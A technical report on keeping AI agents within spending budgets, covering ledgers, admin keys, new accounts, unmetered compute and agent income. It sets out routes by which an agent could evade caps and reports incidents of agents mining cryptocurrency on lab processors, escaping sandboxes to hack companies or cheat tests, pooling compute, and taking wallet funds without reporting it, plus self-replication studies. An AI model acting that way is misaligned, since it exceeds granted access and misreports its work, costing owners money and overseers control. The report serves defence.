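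*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes an internet standard for tokens with a similar design. An agent can create a token with equal or narrower permissions without contacting the original issuer, and a service can verify the whole chain offline. This is convenient when agents work across organizations. But an offline check can't detect that another sub-agent has just spent the last dollar, so the balance has to be kept somewhere else.

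Even tokens that work only once can allow a duplicate payment. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the system tracks only which tokens it has used, it can issue a new one for the same approval, and a total of $1,000 leaves the account.

Their system, CapLease, instead stores a lasting record of the user's approval and how many times the agent may act on it. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call and to "committed" after a receipt. A repeated request uses the same record, and a sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's. The single-use tokens permitted a second action in all 4,036 runs where an agent repeated a call, while CapLease prevented every duplicate. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did just as well,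 so the protection comes from the stored record, not the token.

A company can use both mechanisms. The token proves which tools a sub-agent may use and on whose behalf, and the gateway checks the remaining balance before each paid call.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol preserves the ledger equation, settles each purchase at most once, and stays within the budget when payments complete late. The ledger result holds only if storage is reliable and credits cannot be forged. The limit on real spending also depends on conditions outside the ledger, most importantly complete mediation and an enforceable maximum charge.

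Without complete mediation, an agent with its own cloud login can spend money that is never recorded in the ledger. The equation would still balance, since it covers only the budget the company issued. Issuing two budgets for the same $100 would cause a similar problem.

A maximum is enforceable if something prevents a charge from exceeding the amount reserved for it. An output limit that covers all the charged tokens can do this for a model call, but a card authorization can't. If a provider reveals the price only afterwards and sets no upper limit, no ledger can guarantee a hard cap.

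The full guarantee also depends on the service that receives the payment, which must let the company look up an order by its ID, block it if it is outdated and recognize a repeated request. If the service only sends receipts, losing one can leave money blocked forever. If the agent itself reports what it spent, the ledger shows only whether the internal records agree.

Xu and colleagues also found that preventing duplicates depends on the receiving service. CapLease produced no duplicates across 12,000 simulated crashes and restarts when the service recognized repeated requests, but duplicates occurred when it didn't. Switching workflow software probably won't remove this requirement. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) compared recovery on LangGraph and on Temporal, a system for running programs that can resume after a crash, and found identical outcomes in all 168 pairs of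 tests.

Zhu and Wang also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. It found no violations among the 16,592 states of a model with two units of budget and two agents. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the checker quickly found an unsafe refund. A smaller model of splitting and merging credits also had no violations. These checks are exhaustive only for the small models, so the claims about larger systems depend on the written proofs.

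They then tested working software that ran the ledger and the gateway as separate processes. Across ten scenarios, they killed processes nine times, sent repeated receipts and let payments complete late. A separate program checked the saved records and found no violations. It did detect the overspending in a version with timeout refunds.

This software did not transfer credits between machines or merge credits from two parents, so the evidence for those operations comes from the proofs and small models. The tests used scripted events instead of AI models and did not involve real providers. Zhu and Wang have not tested the protocol in production.

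## Raised limits, new API keys and new accounts

Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps spending within the budget the company issued, but it can't stop someone with the right credential from issuing more.

### Powers that must stay outside the agent

For a budget to be non-raisable, the agent must not be able to do any of the following, directly or through a sub-agent:

- raise, delete or reset a limit, or turn off its enforcement
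- buy credit, turn on automatic top-up or add a payment method
- create keys, projects or accounts that come with their own allowance
- give itself a role that includes any of these powers
- approve its own request for more money

The agent can safely read its limit and remaining balance, which may help it plan.

Deleting a limit can also raise a budget. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* explains that a member's individual monthly limit overrides the limit for their group or type of seat. If the research agent runs under a member with an individual limit of $100, in a group with a limit of $500, deleting the individual limit would raise the agent's budget to $500. A script could also remove a limit by mistake, because an amount of zero blocks paid usage but an empty amount makes it unlimited.

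### Which credentials hold these powers

According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a project member can make paid calls and create more keys for the project. A project owner can also change the project's spend limit. An organization owner can change the organization's limit and create new projects, up to 2,000 by default. If each project had a $100 monthly cap and the organization had no cap, 2,000 projects could spend $200,000 a month, unless OpenAI set a lower ceiling for the account.

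A program with an OpenAI admin key has many of an organization owner's powers. It can replace or delete the organization's hard limit with one request, as OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, it can also create service accounts (identities for programs) and more admin keys. A company that finds an admin key in an agent's files should therefore revoke it and check what the agent created with it. OpenAI's audit log records new keys and service accounts, but only after an organization owner turns it on. Once it is on, only OpenAI's support staff can turn it off.

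The table compares these rights with those in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for API customers. It draws on OpenAI's list of permissions and Anthropic's *Claude Console Roles and Permissions*.

| Action | OpenAI | Claude Console |
|---|---|---|
| Create a key for paid calls | Project members and owners | Developers and admins |
| Create a project or workspace | Organization owners and admin keys | Admins and admin keys |
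| Create a service account | Organization owners, project owners and admin keys | Admins |
| Create an admin key | Organization owners and admin keys | Admins |

Some Anthropic API keys have admin powers but look like ordinary keys. The Admin API accepts a personal key if its creator didn't tie it to one workspace, and the key then has all its creator's permissions. An admin might create such a key for a few scripts and later give it to an agent for model calls. The agent could then change members' roles or create workspaces. A search for the admin key prefix would miss this key. Tying every agent's key to a single workspace solves the problem, because the Admin API rejects such keys.

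Anthropic's Admin API can't create keys, but it can change the status of existing ones. If a company stops an agent by disabling its key, anyone with an admin credential can re-enable the key. Deleting the key is safer because it is permanent.

Monitoring tools can also have more access than they need. According to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*, every admin key from the Claude Console can use all the functions that accept admin keys, so a program that only needs to read costs could also change roles. Keys for Claude Enterprise, the plan with individual limits for members, have separate permissions for reading and changing spend limits. An agent that reports on costs there should get only the permission to read limits.

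An agent that controls a web browser in which an admin is signed in can use the same settings pages as the admin, without needing a key. The agent should have its own browser profile with no saved logins.

OpenAI tells customers to allow up to 30 minutes for role changes to take effect. An agent that spends $3 a minute could therefore spend another $90 after a company removes its permissions, so the company should also revoke the agent's key.

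### How companies and providers decide requests for more

Claude Enterprise has a formal procedure for raising a member's limit:

1. The member clicks a button to request more usage. A member can have only one request open at a time.
2. An admin reviews the member's current limit and spending so far that month. The request includes neither an amount nor a reason.
3. The admin either sets a new limit or denies the request. After a denial, the member's request button disappears for 30 days.

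An agent can't use the request to argue for a large increase, but the admin also has little information for judging whether the work justifies one. The new limit applies every month, so if an admin raises a limit from $500 to $750 for one busy month and forgets to lower it, the member can spend an extra $3,000 over a year.

The "admin" can also be a program that uses a key with permission to change spend limits. Anthropic lets such a program approve requests and suppress the email that normally notifies the member. If the agent can reach that key, it can approve its own increases. Anthropic records whether each approval came from a person or a key, so the company can search for increases that no person approved.

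Providers also raise some of their own limits without a request. OpenAI moves an organization to a higher usage tier as its total credit purchases grow, and higher tiers generally have higher rate limits. Anthropic bases its tiers on usage history and account standing. An agent can therefore help raise these limits by spending money.

With automatic top-up on, the research agent's usage triggers credit purchases, which presumably count towards the next tier. A higher tier lets the agent spend faster, so it can overshoot a delayed cap by more, even if the company hasn't changed that cap. The company can prevent this by setting its own rate limits instead of relying on the provider's.

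### The levels at which spending adds up

A new key may give an agent more to spend, depending on whether a higher-level cap counts the new key's spending together with the old key's.

| Level | What starts a new total | Example of a cap at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A new key | A key budget in LiteLLM |
| Project or workspace | A new project or workspace | OpenAI's project limit |
| Organization | A new organization at the provider | Anthropic's tier cap |
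| Payer | Another card, wallet or billing account | A virtual card's lifetime limit |
| Legal person | Another company or individual | The company's own ledger of all payments |

In general, a new identity gets around a cap only if it is created at or above the level at which the cap totals spending. A new key gets around a cap on the old key, but its spending still counts towards a cap on the organization. A new organization gets around that cap too, because its spending is totaled separately.

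Suppose each key has a cap of $20 and each organization has a cap of $100. If the agent can create keys, the most it can spend is:

exposure = number of organizations × min($100, keys per organization × $20)

| What the agent can use | Sum of the key caps | Most it can spend |
|---|---|---|
| One key | $20 | $20 |
| Three keys | $60 | $60 |
| Five keys | $100 | $100 |
| Fifty keys | $1,000 | $100 |
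| Fifty keys in each of two organizations | $2,000 | $200 |

These figures assume that the caps take effect immediately. The number of keys includes deleted ones, because an agent that spends a key's full limit and then replaces the key can spend another $20.

An agent that has one key and can create more can spend up to the organization's $100 cap, including money that everyone else in the organization needs. Most companies would set that cap much higher, perhaps at $10,000, and the key's $20 limit would then give almost no protection.

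An agent's effective spending limit is the lowest cap that covers everything it can create. For the research agent, this could be a $100 cap on its own project. Creating more keys in that project wouldn't let it spend more, as long as it can't create or join other projects.

A cap on the organization isn't always enough, because a customer can set up a separate organization with its own billing, as Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* explains. If both organizations pay from one card, the card's limit covers both, though it may block a payment only after the company owes the money. Each model provider's cap covers only spending with that provider, so a company that uses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to track the combined total itself.

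### What providers check when a customer opens an account

A new account can start with a new spending total, so providers try to limit what a customer can gain by opening several. Identity checks tie each account to a person or company, so the provider can recognize a returning customer and apply one limit to all their accounts. But an email address or phone number is weak evidence that two accounts belong to different people. More thorough checks usually happen only once, so they don't show who or what is using the account later.

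Payment verification shows that a card or bank account is valid, which makes unpaid bills less likely. It doesn't prove that the cardholder agreed to the customer account. One company can also have many valid cards, so counting cards is a poor way to count customers.

Low starting tiers limit the damage a new account can do before the provider knows much about its owner. Anthropic may put a new organization in an Evaluation tier, with limits below its standard ones, to prevent fraud and abuse. These limits rise automatically as the organization builds a usage history. They apply to each account separately, so twenty accounts with a starting limit of $50 each could spend $1,000 in total. Mandiant has reported attackers pooling accounts, which suggests this weakness matters in practice.

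Providers that offer free credit often allow it only once per customer. That rule works only if the provider recognizes a customer who signs up again. Free credit costs the company nothing, but it lets an agent do more work than its $100 would buy.

All these checks protect the provider from fraud and unpaid bills, but they don't protect the company from its own agent. If the research agent opened a second account in the company's real name and paid with the company's real card, the account could pass every check, and the provider wouldn't know about the $100 budget.

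### Accounts that agents can open for themselves

Some providers now let agents open accounts as an ordinary product feature. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that an agent can create a Cloudflare account for its user, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and receive an API token. The feature works through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool that offers services from more than 60 providers:

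1. The user signs in to Stripe and adds a payment method.
2. The agent chooses a service from a catalogue.
3. Stripe confirms the user's identity to the provider, which creates an account for the user. If the user already has an account there, the provider asks for permission to use it.
4. Stripe gives the provider a token for charging the user, and the provider returns credentials that the agent can use.

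The identity check is fairly strong here because Stripe has already identified the account's owner. Spending is also charged to that user's payment method, with a default limit of $100 a month per provider.

That limit applies to each provider separately, so each new provider brings a new allowance. Stripe explains that three providers with a $100 limit can charge $300 in total. Sixty could charge $6,000 a month. To cap the total, Stripe advises users to set individual limits that add up to their budget. But a provider without an individual limit still gets the general one, so an agent can exceed the budget by adding another provider.

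The catalogue also includes AI services such as OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies. An agent could add one of these services as a normal part of building an app, and the company's own gateway wouldn't count calls to it.

The agent may also be able to change the limit. According to Stripe's *projects billing*, agents add services with the same tool that sets and updates spend limits. If a limit blocks a service, Stripe's troubleshooting advice is to raise the limit, and an agent that looked up the error could follow this advice without intending to evade a control. Stripe's guides don't describe a separate approval for increases.

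The tool can also accept confirmation prompts and providers' terms automatically. An accepted prompt therefore doesn't prove that a person approved the purchase, even though Cloudflare says a person must accept its terms.

A company can close this gap by keeping the Stripe login away from the agent. The agent would instead request services through a small program that adds only approved ones and has no function for changing limits. A virtual card with its own limit would also cap total payments to all providers, though not what the company could owe them. Cloudflare suggests that users who raise the default limit set up budget alerts, but an alert can't replace the cap.

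### Spending from someone else's account

If an agent uses another company's API key, the charges don't count toward any of its own company's budgets. Only caps on the key owner's account can stop the spending.

On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used a startup's Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges, as The Register first reported. The startup had three developers in Mexico and normally spent about $180 a month, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the victim feared bankruptcy and called for a spending cap on each API and an automatic freeze when usage is abnormal.

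Any budget the thief had was irrelevant because the charges went to the startup. A hard cap on the startup's account would have limited the loss. Charges averaged about $29 a minute, so a cap with a ten-minute delay would have let through roughly $290 beyond the limit. But TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warned in November 2026 that victims can face bills of $100,000 within minutes, possibly before a delayed cap takes effect.

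A theft can also continue for weeks if nobody is watching the account. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it didn't lose that money. But with free credit, there is also no unusually large invoice to reveal the theft. An account that somebody else pays for needs a cap and an alert as much as any other.

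Developers had put Google API keys for services such as Maps on public web pages, and some of these keys later gained access to Gemini without their owners' knowledge. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets but then Gemini changed the rules* reports that its researchers gave Google a list of 2,863 exposed keys. Google first called the behaviour intended, then accepted it as a bug and began blocking exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security's later post, *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, reports that Gemini now rejects keys without restrictions. Google also planned to stop accepting its standard keys for Gemini by September 2026 and replace them with keys tied to service accounts.

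*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a forum post about a $14,000 bill at a Brazilian tire shop, points out that the app's own rate limits couldn't cover calls made directly to Google with the key.

An agent that reads a lot of code and web pages may come across other people's API keys and use one after a refusal. A network rule that forces the agent's paid calls through the gateway stops it from using such a key directly. The gateway should also discard any provider key the agent sends and use only its own. These measures protect both the company and the key's owner, whose account may have no spending cap.

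### What the defences cost

The most important defence is keeping admin credentials on a machine the agent can't reach. This makes legitimate changes slower. If the research agent runs out of money at night, its work may have to wait until someone with the right login is awake. A larger initial budget would reduce these delays but increase the possible loss.

Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use a stolen key. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists preset lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, and an organization can set a maximum. Nobody can extend or reactivate an expired key. However, an expiry time does not cap spending. Anthropic's lowest published rate limits allow $12 a minute at the research agent's prices, so someone could spend $2,160 with a three-hour key. Anthropic sends no expiry warning for keys with lifetimes under seven days, so a long task can fail partway through.

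A new policy may not apply to existing keys. Mistral's *API key expiration policy* says that the maximum key lifetime is off by default and applies only to keys created after an admin turns it on. Older keys, including those that never expire, keep working until someone revokes them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let programs exchange an existing identity, such as one from a cloud service, for a short-lived access token. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that this leaves no permanent Anthropic key to leak. But Anthropic's software renews the token automatically, so the agent keeps its access while its identity remains valid. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret can undermine the system if it can be exchanged for such an identity. The setup takes more work than copying a key, and the company using it must protect the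 service that issues the identities.

A list of allowed network addresses can stop an outsider from using a stolen key. It gives less protection against the company's own agent, whose calls may come from an allowed address.

Secret scanning searches code and documents for text that looks like a key. It can find a forgotten key before an agent or a thief does, but it may miss keys in unusual formats or in places it can't read. It also produces false alarms. Revoking a real key can break any app that still uses it, so someone has to find those apps first, and the key remains usable in the meantime.

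Blocking sign-up and billing pages keeps an agent with a browser from opening accounts there, but it can also interfere with legitimate work, such as comparing prices. Tools such as Stripe Projects don't need a sign-up page, so the company has to restrict them too.

Human approval is useful for unexpected costs, but repeated requests can wear a reviewer down. If a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of requests, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval after 50 requests is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Fatigue would probably raise that chance. Anthropic's 30-day wait after a denial would allow about 12 requests a year, which lowers the chance to about 22%. But the wait applies to each member separately and doesn't stop an agent from asking an admin by email.

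The company should count the requests to raise a limit in each run, including those from sub-agents, and stop accepting them after one or two denials. The reviewer also needs to see the original budget and the sum of all earlier increases, because ten requests for $50 may each seem reasonable but together turn a $100 budget into $600. A fixed ceiling on the total increase, which the reviewer can't change alone, would limit the cost of a wrong approval.

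## Compute and services paid for outside the budget

An agent can use far more than its budget would buy without a raised limit, a new key or a new account. Every monetary meter adds up the charges to one payer, so it counts nothing when the agent uses computing that this payer isn't billed for. What the research agent uses has two parts:

value of what the agent uses = charges to its budget + market value of what it gets without such a charge

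A spend budget limits only the charges.

### Six sources that the meter misses

| Source | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free tiers | A search service gives every visitor 1,000 free queries a month | The service |
| Machines the company already owns | The agent processes data on office workstations at night | The company, mostly as electricity |
| Locally run models | A freely downloadable model summarizes documents on one of those workstations | The company, mostly as electricity |
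| Services that users or other agents pay for | A colleague's agent reads 200 documents on request | The colleague's budget |
| Money the agent earns | The agent sells copies of its survey and spends the proceeds on model calls | The buyers |
| Compute used without permission | The agent runs jobs on a machine that nobody gave it | The machine's owner |

One free tier is too small to matter, but an agent can use many of them. Ten search services with 1,000 free queries a month each would give the research agent $100 worth of searches every month, as much as its lifetime budget.

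Calls to a local model can escape the count even at a gateway, since LiteLLM exempts models priced at zero.

Help from other agents is harder to classify. If one company owns all the agents, it pays for everything, but no single budget shows what the survey cost. Twenty agents with $100 each could together spend $2,000 on the survey without any of them exceeding its limit. The rules for sub-agents don't prevent this, because the research agent didn't create the other nineteen.

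### $100 on the meter and $300 beside it

Suppose the company has five workstations that stand idle at night, each about as fast as the computer the research agent rents for $2 an hour. The agent has a login to them because it once had to fetch data there. It runs its data processing on all five for ten hours a night over three nights, using 150 machine-hours that would have cost $300 to rent. Over the same three days it spends its $100 budget on model calls and searches, and the gateway then refuses further calls. Although the gateway enforced the cap correctly, the agent used $400 worth of services.

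The cost to the company depends on whether anyone else needed the machines. If each workstation draws an extra 500 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the three nights add $11.25 to the bill. If another team had to rent computers because the workstations were busy, the loss could reach $300.

This arrangement might suit a company that set the budget to protect its money. But some companies also use a budget to limit how much an agent can do, and this one now allows four times as much work as the ledger shows. The agent may even continue after the $100 is gone, if a workstation can run a model good enough for the survey and the agent's program can switch to it.

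### Money the agent earns

Income extends a budget if it goes into the balance that the agent spends from:

days until the money runs out = budget / (daily cost − daily income)

An agent with $100 and costs of $20 a day runs out of money after five days. If it also earns $15 a day, the money lasts 20 days, and if it earns $20 a day, the money never runs out.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes this break-even point as one stage toward an agent that sustains itself without a human sponsor. The agent's expected income has to cover the cost of model calls, tools, rented machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. At this stage the agent still depends on a particular machine or account, so shutting that down stops the agent however much money it has. The agent can survive such a shutdown only when it can also copy itself to new machines faster than people can take the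 copies down.

There is little evidence that agents can steadily earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, less than the $336 it would cost to run the research agent's computer for that long. They also mention a system that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week, so the same income would leave a small profit. On a benchmark of freelance projects, leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard, but that result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend.

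The defence is simple when the company controls where the agent's earnings go. They should go into an account the agent can't spend from, and the ledger should count gross spending. A ledger that subtracts income would show zero spending after the agent had earned $100 and spent $100, so the full budget would still be available.

Some proposals would let successful agents have more resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations controlled by AI agents, whose resources grow if the agents do well. It argues that agents need compute to pursue any goal, so whoever controls their resources can influence what they do. Letting an agent's resources grow with its success is incompatible with a lifetime budget, though it may be a sensible incentive.

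### Whether agents can obtain compute

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. On these, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

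The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. Obtaining money and compute matters more for a budget, because an agent can briefly use someone else's computer without copying itself there or keeping permanent access. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, but tools such as Stripe Projects have since made it easier for agents to buy services.

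In later tests, models have completed the harder steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that freely downloadable models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there, and that the leading models did so substantially more often.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it covers point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review only covers systems up to mid-2025, so it isn't a reason to discount the newer result.

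### What agents have done with other people's resources

The best-known case of an AI agent obtaining compute without being asked involves ROME, a model from a laboratory that Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* links to the Chinese retail company Alibaba. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME's technical report, an agent in training diverted some of the laboratory's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had requested and the task didn't require. The report describes this as a side effect of training and doesn't connect it with any budget. A cap on model calls would not have counted the mining, because the laboratory had already paid for the processors.

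Several laboratories disclosed incidents in 2026, and most of them had nothing to do with money:

- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Their main aim was to cheat on the tests.
- Anthropic's models hacked three real companies during security tests that should have had no internet access, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that they were trying to cheat, and the account mentions no budget.
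- In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. They did so to complete their task, and AISI had given them internet access on purpose.
- OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model got around its sandbox to publish its results. The aim was to follow a benchmark's instructions.

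OpenAI reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled computing power across runs that were supposed to be separate, so a limit on each run would not have limited the computing used for any one task. OpenAI also describes a smaller incident in which the long-running model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring its owner's other machines. OpenAI judged this to be minor and found no good reason for it, but a similar search could lead an agent to five idle workstations.

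In the closest case to evading a budget, an OpenAI agent with no money paid network fees from a wallet that didn't belong to it so that it could finish a coding task, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The fees were in test tokens with no market value. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the agent had first tried to get free tokens. The agent didn't mention the wallet when it reported that the work was done, and OpenAI found out three months later. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's own report of where its resources came from.

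Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers built an agent specifically to run at someone else's expense.

None of these cases shows an agent reaching a spending cap and then looking for outside compute to continue. The wallet case is close, because a shortage of funds prompted the search. The laboratories' cases come from training, tests and internal use, sometimes with safeguards turned off, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Milder behaviour, such as switching to a free search service after a refusal, is also unlikely to appear in an incident report.

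### Whether this is a budget problem at all

A security engineer might object that an agent that can get compute elsewhere has already bypassed more basic controls, such as network rules and protected credentials. Overspending would then be a minor worry, and better metering wouldn't help.

This is right about compute used without permission. A company that finds its agent on someone else's machine has a security incident and should shut the agent down before correcting the ledger. But an agent can use the other sources in the table without breaking in. Free tiers are open to anyone, a colleague's agent answers requests because its developers built it to, and the research agent already had a login to the workstations. An agent could use all of these through carelessness alone. The agent in the wallet case also tried the free option first, so agents looking for resources may usually start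 with the permitted sources.

### Limits on outbound connections

A network rule that lets the agent's machine reach only a gateway and a short list of addresses protects the gateway's count. It also blocks most free tiers, outside services that other people pay for, and marketplaces where an agent could earn money.

Network monitoring can also reveal computing that no budget records. Alibaba Cloud's firewall gave the first sign of ROME's mining when it flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, though the training metrics hadn't raised an alarm. After its own incident, AISI decided to require a justification for internet access in each evaluation and to build finer network controls into its security tests. OpenAI is further isolating its higher-risk work from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*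 (2026).

These limits don't cover activity inside the network, including on the five workstations and any model that runs on them. The mining was detected because it had to communicate with the outside, but an agent that used the same processors for a long calculation might not cause unusual traffic. An agent can also reach the internet through an approved internal service that has its own internet access, so the company has to restrict that service too.

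The restrictions can be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited form, but reports great cost and delays to its research.

### Quotas on processors and time

A quota limits computing directly, whatever its price. The operator can set how many processors and how much memory an agent may use, and for how long. The sandbox software that ROME's developers use lets an operator configure these resources and see how much each sandbox has consumed.

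The quota has to limit total machine-hours. A limit of five workstations with no time limit would allow 3,600 machine-hours in a 30-day month, worth $7,200 at the rental price. A quota of 50 machine-hours would have reduced the agent's unmetered use from $300 to $100. A sub-agent's machine-hours should count against its parent's quota, just as its spending should count against its parent's budget.

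A compute quota covers both local models and data processing, but it doesn't distinguish cryptocurrency mining from other work. ROME's agent used processors that the laboratory had already assigned to training, so a quota could have limited the diversion but not prevented it. A quota on the company's machines also doesn't count computing done elsewhere.

An agent might also react to a quota by looking for other machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test for this in which agents must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly takes away computing resources. Evaluators check whether the agents copy themselves elsewhere.

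### A notional price for internal machines

The company can also charge its own machines to the agent's budget, although no money changes hands. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, would treat a job much like a model call:

1. The agent asks for five workstations for ten hours.
2. At a notional price of $2 an hour, the scheduler reserves $100 in the ledger that also covers model calls.
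3. If the balance is too low, it refuses the job. Otherwise it starts the job and stops it after ten hours at the latest.
4. If the job finishes after six hours, the scheduler settles for $60 and returns $40.

One night on the workstations could now use up the whole budget, so the agent has to choose between computing and model calls.

The right price for an hour on an idle workstation depends on what the budget is for. Charging only for electricity, at 7.5 cents an hour, protects the company's cash but lets the agent use about 1,333 machine-hours for $100. Charging the full $2 limits how much the agent can do, but gives it no reason to prefer an idle workstation to a rented computer, which costs the company more cash. Charging $1 would make the workstations more attractive and allow twice as many hours as charging $2.

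Setting separate limits, such as $100 and 50 machine-hours, avoids the need for an exchange rate. This is probably the better choice when the company cares about both its bill and the scale of the agent's work.

The scheduler meters only the jobs that go through it. The research agent logged in to the workstations directly, so its jobs would have cost nothing under either scheme. The company has to remove that login.

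### Customer checks by compute providers

The company's own controls do not cover a machine that the agent rents elsewhere with money it has earned. The machine's provider may be the only party that can link the machine to a person or company. A provider that verifies its customers can refuse anonymous buyers and knows whom to contact when an account behaves strangely.

These checks don't apply to free services that need no account or to machines the company already owns. The provider still doesn't know the agent's budget.

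Payments that don't require an identity leave another gap. Qu and colleagues note that whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its funds, whether or not the wallet is tied to a verified person. Some services that sell access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency, and cloud services that accept it are emerging. An agent with its own funds can avoid a provider that checks its customers by using one that doesn't. The company would then have no account to close and might not know which provider to ask to turn the machine off.
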